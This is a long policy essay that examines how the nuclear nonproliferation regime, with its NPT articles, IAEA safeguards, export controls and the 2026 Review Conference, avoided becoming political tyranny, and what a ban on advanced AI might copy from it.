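# Why nuclear nonproliferation did not grow into political tyranny, and what an AI ban could copy

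## The nonproliferation regime and what would count as tyranny

The nuclear nonproliferation regime consists of the treaties, inspections, export controls and state pressure that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Its core is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and now includes nearly every state. The treaty allows five members to have nuclear weapons. All the others have promised not to have them, and almost all admit international inspectors to check that they are keeping that promise. Governments suspected of cheating have faced sanctions, air strikes and, in Iraq's case, invasion.

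In more than half a century, the nonproliferation ban has not grown into a government over the states that accept it, even though it is broad and backed by inspections and sometimes by bombing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspecting body in Vienna, does not set taxes and has no say in who wins elections. Democracies, monarchies and one-party states all live under the same ban, and accepting it has not made their politics more alike.

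Why nuclear nonproliferation did not grow into political tyranny has become a practical question. Some writers on artificial intelligence say that enforcing a worldwide ban on advanced AI would require a world police state, while others cite nuclear control as a counterexample.

### The bargain, article by article

The eleven articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) publishes in full, divide states into two classes by date. Under Article IX, a nuclear-weapon state is one that had built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China qualify, and no later test can move a state into that class. India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

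Under Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help any non-nuclear-weapon state make or acquire them. The non-nuclear-weapon states promise in Article II not to receive such weapons, make them, or seek help in making them. An illicit transfer between two members therefore puts both the supplier and the recipient in breach.

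Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards, meaning the IAEA's accounting, monitoring and inspection of nuclear material. The safeguards cover all such material in peaceful use on the state's territory or under its control, and they exist for "the exclusive purpose of verification" that the state is keeping its treaty promises. The parties also agreed that safeguards should avoid hampering economic or technological development. No member may supply nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to produce it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. Article III does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to admit inspectors themselves.

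In return, the non-nuclear-weapon states got two things. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits every party to negotiate in good faith towards an early end to the nuclear arms race and towards nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets and provides for no inspectors. Even so, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, an overview of the treaty, describes it as the only binding commitment to disarmament that the nuclear-weapon states have made in a multilateral treaty.

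Article X also lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events, related to the treaty's subject, have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must tell the other parties and the UN Security Council what those events are, but it makes the judgment itself and needs nobody's consent. The treaty originally had a twenty-five-year term, and when the parties extended it indefinitely in May 1995, they left the withdrawal clause unchanged.

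Changing the rules from inside is much harder. An amendment needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board, so any one of the five can block it.

Three sets of institutions put the bargain into practice. The IAEA inspects civilian nuclear activity and reports what it finds to a board of 35 states. The board can refer an offender to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Supplier countries set their own export controls on nuclear goods and coordinate them through the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

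### Members, outsiders and nine arsenals

The treaty has 191 parties if North Korea is included, as it is in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, but the other parties have never agreed on whether that withdrawal was valid. UNODA still lists the country's 1985 accession, as Our World in Data's *Status of countries regarding the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2026) notes. Blackburn (2026), in *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*, reported that North Korea's UN envoy declared in May 2026 that the treaty does not bind the country and that outside pressure would not change its status as a nuclear-armed state.

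Palestine was the last to join the treaty, in 2015. India, Israel and Pakistan never signed, and South Sudan, which became independent in 2011, has not joined. On paper, inspection is close to universal among the treaty's non-nuclear-weapon states. The James Martin Center counts three that still lack a comprehensive safeguards agreement: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. It also counts 144 states with an Additional Protocol, an optional further agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

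Nine states have nuclear weapons: the five, plus India, Pakistan, Israel (which does not acknowledge it) and North Korea. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) puts the world total at 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of them were in military stockpiles, and Russia and the United States had some 83 per cent of those (SIPRI, *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026). The four newer nuclear powers either stayed out of the treaty or announced that they had left it, so no state today has the weapons while accepting that Article II binds it.

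### The 2026 Review Conference

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty. The eleventh review conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to language on its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant.

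This time the conference broke down mainly over one sentence. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) quotes the final draft as saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the US delegation insisted on criticism of Iran, while Iran refused it and wanted to restore an earlier passage condemning US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Do Hung Viet, the Vietnamese diplomat who presided, saw no consensus and never put the text forward.

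The blame extends beyond Iran and the United States. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also points to the refusal of the five nuclear-weapon states to talk seriously about disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five, who disagreed on nearly everything else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, which shrank from thirteen pages to eight. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that negotiators removed or weakened several passages, including those on no first use, a halt to producing bomb material, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean keeping the weapons indefinitely.

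The treaty's obligations stand regardless, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, reminded reporters afterwards, and the next conference will meet in 2031. The American delegate called Iran a prolific violator and complained that it had succeeded in "holding Treaty members hostage". The conference could not adopt eight pages of text over the objection of the member it suspects most, so it is not governing that member. This is only partly reassuring, because the states with real power over Iran act mostly outside the conference, and its deadlock does not restrain them.

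### Three tests

Because "tyranny" is a loose word, this report defines it as control that reaches beyond the banned activity into general political life, and that its subjects cannot contest or leave. Three tests make it possible to apply this definition.

The test of *scope* is whether control extends beyond nuclear matters. On paper the NPT passes easily, since Article III limits safeguards to a single purpose. The regime would fail if inspectors made a clean report depend on a country's press laws or its choice of ministers. Sanctions are harder to judge because their stated aim may be purely nuclear while their effects reach the whole economy, so the test has to cover both what the enforcing states demand and whom the sanctions hurt.

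*Reach.* This is whether control falls on ordinary people or on states and facilities. Governments make the promises in the NPT, and inspectors deal with governments and the operators of nuclear plants. Most people in a member state will never meet an inspector or fill in an IAEA form. Reach alone proves little, since speed limits apply to every driver without being despotic. But control that is wide in scope does far more damage when it also applies to individuals.

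*Contestability* is whether those under control can object, refuse or leave. States have used each of these freedoms under the nuclear regime. Members often object, and as of November 2026, 101 states had signed or joined a rival agreement, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which would outlaw the bomb for everybody, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). India, Israel and Pakistan refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it.

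The treaty text cannot settle what consequences a state would face for leaving, and Iran is the current example. The United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, while it was still a party to the treaty. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported it to the Security Council for breaching its obligations, for the first time in twenty years (Murphy, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Such a referral can bring sanctions and asset freezes, though Rowe thought meaningful action unlikely (*IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council for breaching nuclear agreement*, 2026). By mid-November Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal (Euronews, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026). Ten days later one of them, Azizi, said several exit bills were ready and awaiting a decision from the country's leadership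 (RIA Novosti, *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат*, 2026).

So Iran can legally leave the treaty and can openly discuss doing so, but it's unclear whether it could leave without another war. Contestability comes in degrees, and the regime looks weaker on it than on the other two tests.

Tyranny is a separate charge from injustice or violence. A cartel can cheat its customers for decades without governing them, and an air raid can kill people in a country without changing its laws or rulers. At the Review Conference, Iran's delegate spoke of 168 students killed in their classrooms on 28 February, the day the American and Israeli attack began. Even if the tests show that the regime is not tyrannical, that does not rebut his charge of unlawful killing, which would be just as serious if there were no inspectors. Likewise, showing that the regime is unfair,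 or that it has served as a pretext for war, does not prove that it rules anyone.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

The most forceful attack on the regime is that it is a hierarchy nuclear-armed states have imposed on states without nuclear weapons. Jaswant Singh, senior adviser on defence and foreign affairs to India's prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, wrote the best-known version of this argument a few months after India exploded five nuclear devices in May 1998.

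*Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998) starts from the premise that all nations' security interests are equally legitimate. The five nuclear-weapon states insist on keeping their weapons because they believe that deterrence works, and several of them extend its protection to allies across Europe, the Americas and the Pacific. Singh asks why, if deterrence works for them, it would fail for India, which has China on one side and Pakistan on the other. He saw the 1995 extension of the NPT as the turning point because it made a fixed-term arrangement permanent, without conditions, and in his view legitimised five arsenals for good. He also thought the rules did not bind powerful states in practice, and accused China of flatly violating the NPT by helping Pakistan towards the bomb and of facing no penalty for it. He called the existing arrangement "a sort of international nuclear apartheid"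 and would accept either disarmament by everyone or equal security for everyone.

Some of this was special pleading. A critic in the magazine Himal Southasian replied that India had been safer before the tests than ten years earlier, that the nuclear threat to it had fallen, and that talk of fighting apartheid was an excuse for a bomb built for other reasons. The critic may well be right about India's motives, but the treaty is still unequal. It sets a cut-off date for qualifying as a nuclear-weapon state, requires only the other states to accept inspections, and gives the nuclear-weapon states a veto over amendments. Events since then have supported Singh's complaint more than the promise in Article VI. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists, sees growing evidence that the nuclear-weapon states are sidelining their disarmament commitments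 and even walking away from them.

Under the three tests, the charge proves less than its name suggests. On scope, Singh objects only to nuclear matters, such as who may test, who may deter, and who sells reactor and missile technology to whom. He does not complain that the regime dictates how India runs its courts or its economy. On reach, the injured party in his essay is a state, whereas South African apartheid fixed where millions of people could live and whom they could marry. Singh's metaphor fits the inequality of that system but not its rule over people's lives.

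India, the most prominent state to reject the regime, shows that it could be contested. India declined to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998, and Singh could point out that it had broken no treaty in doing so. He was especially bitter about the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which could enter into force only if 44 named states, including India, ratified it. He called this clause coercive. India still stayed out, and the treaty, with 178 ratifications, is not yet in force.

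But India could refuse because it had never joined. A member that comes to share Singh's view has already renounced the weapons, and any of the five recognized nuclear states can block an amendment to the treaty. The member can protest, sign the rival treaty, or give three months' notice of withdrawal and risk the armed states' response. Members therefore keep the right to object, but the more useful forms of objection carry serious consequences, which are much worse for a member like Iran than for a non-member like India.

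## Nuclear material as the point of control

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither can be mined. Natural uranium is about 99.3 per cent uranium-238 and only 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium-235, typically to about 4 per cent for power-station fuel. Uranium counts as highly enriched at 20 per cent or more. Plutonium exists in nature only in traces. Reactors create it inside uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant must then extract it from the spent fuel, which is intensely radioactive.

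Both routes start from uranium and run through industrial plants. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, a plan for international control that the US State Department published in March 1946, seven months after Hiroshima, called uranium "the only natural substance that can maintain a chain reaction". In December 1946, the UN's *First Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council* named uranium and thorium as the only known raw materials for nuclear fuel. Nuclear material is therefore a chokepoint, a scarce physical input that everyone needs for the banned activity, so watching it is enough to police the ban.

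Making the material is also most of the work of building a bomb. By the end of 1945, the American bomb project had spent about $1.19 billion at Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and $390 million at Hanford, which made plutonium, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bombs, cost $74 million, less than a twentieth of the other two combined. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) still called producing fissile material the most difficult step.

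Few places in the world can do it. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, counted roughly 25 civilian plants from which a government or a thieving employee might obtain bomb-usable material. Eighteen of them enriched uranium, and the others separated plutonium or blended it into new reactor fuel. Reactors and fuel stores need watching too, but they are also fixed sites with known operators. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, adds that uranium and plutonium are fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. (Baker's nearest equivalent for AI is the specialised chips that large training runs need.)

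Because inspectors follow a material, they can ignore nearly everything else in a country. They can check that a few kilograms of plutonium are still in their tank without knowing how the country votes, what its newspapers print or whom its citizens telephone. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, full accounting under the standard agreement starts only when uranium is pure enough to enrich or make into fuel, although states with an Additional Protocol must also report on their mines. A government can ask the agency to exempt gram quantities inside measuring instruments. The agency stops tracking material that a plant has used up or diluted beyond nuclear use, and it can agree to release material that has permanently gone into alloys or ceramics.

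### The accounts

The agency measures nuclear material in "significant quantities", each roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make one bomb, allowing for processing losses. A significant quantity is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium. For uranium containing less than 20 per cent uranium-235, which would need further enrichment first, it is 75 kg of uranium-235.

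How often inspectors need to check material also depends on how quickly it could be turned into finished metal parts. The IAEA estimates that a state that had prepared everything else would need days or weeks for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already separate, one to three months for the same material inside spent fuel, and three months to a year for low-enriched uranium. Material that takes less time needs more frequent checks. For separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, the goal is to detect the loss of a significant quantity within a month if it is taken all at once, or within a year of the first removal if it is taken gradually.

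The deadlines exist to give governments time to respond. Wood and colleagues point out that safeguards are meant to reveal proliferation early enough for others to stop it through political intervention, not to prevent it directly.

To find out whether anything is missing, the operator of a plant takes stock at regular intervals, much as a shop does, and inspectors check the results independently. The calculation is simple:

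material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

The part in brackets is the stock that should be there according to the records, and the closing stock is what the staff find. If a store opens the year with 500 fuel assemblies, receives 100, ships 80 and ends with 520, the result is zero, and any other result would need an explanation.

Plants that handle nuclear material as liquids or powders should not expect the difference between their recorded and measured stock to be zero. Some plutonium sticks to the pipes, some leaves in waste that is hard to measure, and every instrument has some error. The difference can even be negative, meaning the plant measures more material than its records show.

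If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and can measure it to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. A shortfall of 40 kg in the books at the end of the year would be well within normal error, but it would also be enough plutonium for five bombs.

A loss would have to be even larger for inspectors to detect it reliably. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, inspectors have to set the alarm at about 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg, to keep false alarms down to 5 per cent. They then have a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real loss only if it exceeds that threshold by another 132 kg, for a total of about 264 kg. Using the same two requirements, Kuperman and colleagues put the detectable loss at 246 kg, more than 30 significant quantities, for a reprocessing plant that handles 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year.

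This falls far short of the standard the IAEA's outside advisers recommended, a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion, with false alarms below 5 per cent. The agency acknowledged that it could not reach that level for a single significant quantity and adopted a looser goal based on what its instruments could do. Kuperman and colleagues object that the agency fitted the standard to the equipment. They are right about the largest plants, but an official US study on file at the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, found that better plant design would let inspectors meet the goals at a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year. Plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need some further capability.

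More sensitive alarms would not help much, because they would also go off falsely more often. Each false alarm would interrupt the plant's work, and Kuperman and colleagues warn from past experience that operators may start to ignore the alarms or switch them off. Counting more often would help in theory. Marvin Miller, an MIT researcher, calculated in 1990 that weekly stocktaking could reveal the sudden loss of one significant quantity, but a full stocktake of a large plant takes about a week.

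Inspectors therefore watch the plutonium as well as counting it. They point cameras at the pools where spent fuel is stored, and they put seals on tanks. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a tank, without inspectors having to weigh anything to within 1 per cent. Inspectors on site can also check that the plant's layout and measuring equipment match what the operator has declared. Seals and cameras cannot cover every part of such a complicated plant, and Kuperman and colleagues regard them as a complement to good accounts, not a replacement.

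This surveillance is confined to nuclear plants, where the cameras record employees at work. The loudest complaints have come from governments and plant operators. In 2004, for example, Brazil at first kept inspectors from seeing equipment at its Resende enrichment plant, citing commercial secrets, but the two sides later agreed on a visit.

### The suppliers' lists

Accounts cover only the material that a state has declared. The regime also controls equipment, to make it harder to build an undeclared plant. The NPT's supply rule applies to equipment "especially designed or prepared" for producing fissile material, but the treaty does not define that phrase. According to the Zangger Committee's *History*, fifteen supplier states met in Vienna between 1971 and 1974, under the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, to agree on a definition. They produced a "trigger list", so called because exporting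 anything on it triggers safeguards. The recipient may not use the goods for explosives, must accept IAEA safeguards on them, and may re-export them only to a state that also accepts safeguards. The committee now has 39 members.

India's nuclear test of 1974 showed that this was not enough. India had taken the plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor that used American heavy water. The following year, seven major suppliers began meeting in London (Reitmann 2025, *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*). They included France, which had not yet joined the NPT and so was not on the Zangger Committee. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 participating governments.

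The group keeps two lists. Its own trigger list covers nuclear material, reactors, and the plants, equipment, technology and software for enriching uranium, reprocessing spent fuel, making reactor fuel and producing heavy water. To receive these goods, a non-nuclear-weapon state must put all its nuclear material under safeguards, and the group sets extra conditions for enrichment and reprocessing technology. The second list, which dates from 1992, covers dual-use goods, such as certain valves, pumps and lasers, that have ordinary industrial uses but could also help a weapons programme.

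Most dual-use entries include technical criteria, so that only the more advanced versions need a licence. According to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, members ask whether proliferators have sought an item and whether controlling it is feasible before they add it to the list. They also discuss dropping items that have become too widely available to control. This limits how far the lists can grow in practice, because controlling something that every machine shop sells would take a lot of work and add very little security.

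The group has no inspectors or formal secretariat, its rules are not legally binding, and it takes no collective decisions on individual sales. An exporter applies to its own government for a licence, and the UK government's *Export of nuclear equipment, material and technology* sets out for British firms what officials will consider. Governments tell one another about refusals so that a buyer turned away in one country cannot simply try the next.

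Reitmann reports that export controls covered only 2 per cent of the European Union's exports in 2022 and led to refusals for 0.04 per cent. These figures include all export controls, so the nuclear share must be smaller. Developing countries have long complained that the rules hamper their access to nuclear energy. Reitmann answers that two UN reviews in 2022 contained no evidence of needless harm to peaceful trade, although the group's confidential meetings do little to reassure outsiders. The rules also apply unequally. In 2008, at Washington's initiative, the group exempted India from the demand for full safeguards, even though India had never joined the NPT. This favouritism supports the charge of hierarchy, but it did not involve surveillance of anyone's private life.

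### Where the chokepoint leaks

Dual-use goods were the first serious gap in the controls. Before 1991, Iraq bought unlisted industrial goods and used them to build equipment that was on the control list. The suppliers responded with the dual-use list and, in 2004, a "catch-all" rule. Under this rule, governments should require a licence even for an unlisted item if the buyer may intend it for a nuclear explosive programme.

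The catch-all rule depends on the purpose of the goods, whereas the trigger list describes objects, which a customs officer can in principle compare with the description. For dual-use sales more generally, officials already ask whether the goods suit the buyer's declared use and whether the buyer has been involved in covert procurement. Control thus spread from specialised nuclear equipment to much of advanced engineering, and from the goods to the customers. Those customers are mostly firms and institutes, however, and people who do not trade in precision equipment will never have to explain a purchase.

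The second leak came through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for Urenco, a European enrichment consortium. He copied designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and took them home, along with his knowledge of which companies made the parts. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) identifies that knowledge as the basis of his later network. After building up Pakistan's enrichment programme, he used his purchasing operation to sell to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

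*AQ Khan Redux?* (2023), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, describes the Libyan order as the largest. It was for a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, which required around a million parts. A factory in Malaysia machined many of them, and the network shipped them through Dubai. Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia* reported Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, as saying that components designed in one country could pass through three others before use in a fifth. On 4 October 2003 the German-flagged ship BBC China made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where the authorities removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge components. Libya publicly gave up its weapons programmes that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television early in 2004.

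How much damage Khan did is still disputed. Libya barely unpacked much of what it bought from him, and some of the equipment was of such poor quality that he had to replace it. But Iran began with his drawings and samples and went on to develop at least ten centrifuge models.

This leak did widen surveillance of people. Western intelligence services had informants inside the network, and in 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges states to maintain export controls and make private trafficking a crime. Individuals as well as governments now had to answer for spreading the technology. But the targets were dealers and their suppliers, and investigators of the Libyan programme identified only about half a dozen key workshops. The seizure required informants, a list of container numbers and a cooperative port but, as far as is publicly known, no mass surveillance of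 Malaysians or Italians.

The centrifuge is the hardest gap to close because it weakens the assumption that making fissile material takes a large, conspicuous plant. Centrifuge plants use far less electricity than older enrichment plants, and from outside they can look like any other industrial building. They also have a legitimate civilian purpose, but according to Wood and colleagues, a plant just large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could make enough highly enriched uranium for dozens of weapons a year.

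Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that nearly all states could now build the basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British studies. If he is right, export controls can slow a determined government but cannot stop it, and the nonproliferation regime's survival owes more to governments not wanting the bomb than its defenders tend to admit. Iran's centrifuge programme gives him some support, since it ran secretly for more than fifteen years before outsiders revealed it in 2002, although Iran did have Khan's help.

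Baker's survey of the inspection record is more reassuring. The older safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed undeclared ones, but the weapons programmes behind the missed sites all came to light or ended before they produced a weapon. Baker found no known major failure where an Additional Protocol was in force, although a secret plant that was never detected would not appear in the record. Even so, only nine states have nuclear arsenals, though nearly any state could build centrifuges.

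If any competent group of engineers can build the machines, governments will be tempted to watch the engineers. American officials felt this temptation by 1960, when Secretary of State Christian Herter and John McCone, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, tried to work with European allies to put centrifuge research under secrecy and export controls, according to the National Security Archive. Controlling knowledge in this way affects people more directly than counting plutonium does.

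To help inspectors find hidden plants, states with an Additional Protocol must also report their exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors rely partly on tips that national intelligence agencies volunteer from their spies and satellites. This spying does affect people, chiefly those in or near a suspected programme. Kemp proposes looking more closely at why states want nuclear weapons, which would require diplomacy but not the surveillance of more people.

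### A negotiated line

The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the IAEA, argues that states negotiated the line between peaceful and military uses of nuclear technology, rather than finding it already drawn by physics. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she disputes the claim that nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and dangerous uses and that AI has none. She points out that most proliferation crises were arguments about where the line was. The negotiations were political, legal and technical, and states adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not necessarily the most foolproof.

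The record supports her claim. India called its 1974 explosion peaceful. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so Iran could defend its enrichment programme as civilian while the Security Council demanded in 2006 that it stop. A non-nuclear-weapon state may even withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a military use, such as powering a submarine, if it makes an arrangement with the IAEA and does not use the material for explosives.

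The first attempt to decide which nuclear work to control, in 1946, was openly political. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* divided nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities and proposed that an international agency control the dangerous ones. It warned against giving the agency a monopoly over everything nuclear, partly because this would disrupt so many American industrial and economic practices that effective international control might become unattainable.

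The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's line between safe and dangerous nuclear activities was also less secure than it looked. It relied in part on "denaturing", which meant adulterating fissile material to make it hard to use in a bomb. On 9 April 1946, twelve days after the report was published, the US Department of State announced that scientists from the bomb project had just met to consider how much safety denaturing offered. By December, the UN commission was describing an "intimate relation" between the activities needed for peaceful purposes and those needed for weapons.

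Röhrlich's objection therefore refutes the claim that the technology alone made the regime harmless, but the technology still mattered. Negotiators could argue over a 20 per cent threshold for highly enriched uranium because laboratories can measure enrichment, and they could set a significant quantity of plutonium at 8 kg because plutonium can be weighed. This made narrow controls possible, and the negotiators had their own reasons to choose them. If they had instead tried to ban the understanding of nuclear physics, inspectors would have needed access to every university.

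## What inspectors may do and how their mandate stayed narrow

Nuclear controls could have been much stronger. The Acheson-Lilienthal report of 1946 sorted nuclear work into safe and dangerous activities. It proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or lease the world's uranium and thorium mines and run every plant that enriched uranium or made plutonium in quantity. Governments and firms could do the safe work themselves, under licence.

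### The world authority of 1946

Five consultants wrote the report. David Lilienthal, a public-utility administrator, led them, and Robert Oppenheimer was their leading scientist. They considered a plain ban with inspectors, but saw no security in a treaty that relied only on "inspection and similar police-like methods". If countries kept their own enrichment plants and merely promised to use them peacefully, inspectors would have to watch every stage of the work and guess at the intentions behind it. If the Authority alone could own such plants, any plant in national hands would be a violation, and inspectors would only have to find it. The consultants chose international ownership partly to avoid needing a large nuclear police force.

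Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman sent to the UN, presented an altered version on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and added penalties for any country that held a bomb or bomb material illegally, seized one of the Authority's plants, interfered with its work or ran a dangerous project without a licence. He wanted the penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible, with no member of the Security Council able to veto them. The United States would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had, but only once the control system was working.

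Five days later, Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union by proposing the reverse order. A treaty would first ban the weapons and require all stocks to be destroyed within three months, and the details of control would follow. He refused to give up the veto, and he later objected that the Authority would interfere in countries' economic life. On 30 December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Baruch's stand on the veto made agreement harder, but it probably mattered less than the Soviet Union's secret work on its own bomb, which it tested in August 1949, and the United States' refusal to disarm first.

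The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to go further than Baruch. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he argued that only an international government with a monopoly of serious armed force could permanently prevent great wars. Its military units would mix nationalities so that no country could easily use them for its own purposes. In those years he was willing to press the Soviet Union to join even at the risk of war. He was still calling for an armed World Authority when he published *Has Man a Future?* in 1961, though by then he was a famous campaigner against nuclear weapons.

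Both bodies would have done badly on the test of contestability. Baruch's Authority would have faced no veto, and a country that took back its own plants would have committed a punishable offence. Its scope might also have been wide in practice, because many people in 1946 expected nuclear power to become a major source of energy, and the Authority would have decided where the large reactors went. Russell's World Authority would have had the only serious army on earth, so other countries would have had to rely entirely on the good behaviour of whoever ran it. Nuclear control is therefore mild partly because of the Cold War, when neither superpower would submit to an authority it could not block.

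### A smaller agency

The IAEA grew out of a more modest proposal by President Eisenhower in December 1953 for an agency that would store nuclear material donated by the powers and help other countries use it peacefully. Its founding treaty, the Statute, took effect in July 1957. The agency would promote nuclear energy and check that its help did not serve military purposes. It could inspect only the projects it assisted and whatever else governments asked it to check. If a country broke the rules, the agency could withdraw its help, suspend the country's membership rights and report the matter to the UN, but it had no forces or courts of its own.

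Article III of the Statute, the IAEA's founding treaty, requires the agency to respect the sovereign rights of states. It also bars the agency from making its assistance depend on political, economic or military conditions that conflict with the Statute. For example, the IAEA would violate the Statute if it withheld reactor advice until a government freed its press.

Some people objected even to this narrow mandate. At the conference that approved the Statute in 1956, the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha warned that safeguards would divide the world into atomic haves and have-nots, and that the agency would dominate the have-nots. Four decades later, Jaswant Singh complained of nuclear apartheid.

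On paper, the Statute gave inspectors sweeping rights wherever safeguards applied. They had access "at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involved safeguarded material or equipment. The next round of negotiations narrowed these rights.

That round followed from the NPT, which made inspection compulsory for almost every state without the bomb. Among those states, the industrial ones had the most to lose, above all West Germany and Japan. Their nuclear firms competed with American and British firms that the treaty did not require anyone to inspect, and they worried about cost, delay and industrial espionage. They also had bargaining power, since the NPT would have been worth much less without them. From June 1970 a committee open to all IAEA members worked out a model agreement in Vienna, and these commercial worries shaped much of it. The inspectors' mandate is narrow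 largely because governments were protecting their companies, and citizens' privacy benefited as a side effect.

### What the standard agreement allows

The result was the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Nearly all non-nuclear-weapon states in the NPT have an agreement on this model. Earlier agreements had covered particular plants or shipments. The newer ones cover a country's whole fuel cycle, but inspectors verify the material at certain strategic points, as an IAEA paper from 1989 explains.

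During routine inspections, inspectors may go only to the accounting records and to a plant's strategic points. Strategic points are places, chosen from the plant's design drawings, where inspectors can measure or watch the nuclear material. Together, they must yield all the information that safeguards need. The agency must ask for no more information than it needs, protect commercial secrets, and avoid unduly interfering with the plant's operation. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, and the state may send officials to accompany them as long as this does not slow them down.

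Operators usually get at least 24 hours' notice of an inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week at most others. But the agency may carry out some routine inspections unannounced, choosing them at random.

The agreement even limits how much inspecting the agency can do. Its unit is the inspector-day, which is up to eight hours of access by one inspector, and 300 of these make an inspector-year. A reactor or a sealed store counts for at most a sixth of an inspector-year, or 50 days. The upper limit for a plant that processes plutonium or more highly enriched uranium follows a formula:

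maximum inspector-days per year = 30 × √E

E is the plant's inventory or its yearly throughput, whichever is larger, measured in "effective kilograms", which for plutonium are ordinary kilograms. A plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year could receive up to about 2,680 inspector-days, or nearly nine inspector-years. Because of the square root, the limit only doubles for a plant four times as large. This reduces the burden on operators of large plants, but measurement errors can hide the most plutonium at the biggest plants.

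A state can also refuse an individual inspector. The agency proposes each inspector by name, nationality and rank, and the government may object then or at any later time, without giving a reason. The agency must then propose somebody else. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the director general can take the matter to the board. The right to refuse protects a country from inspectors it suspects of spying, but also lets it remove the ones who know its plants best. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) cites Iran's withdrawal of approval for experienced inspectors as an example of its poor cooperation.

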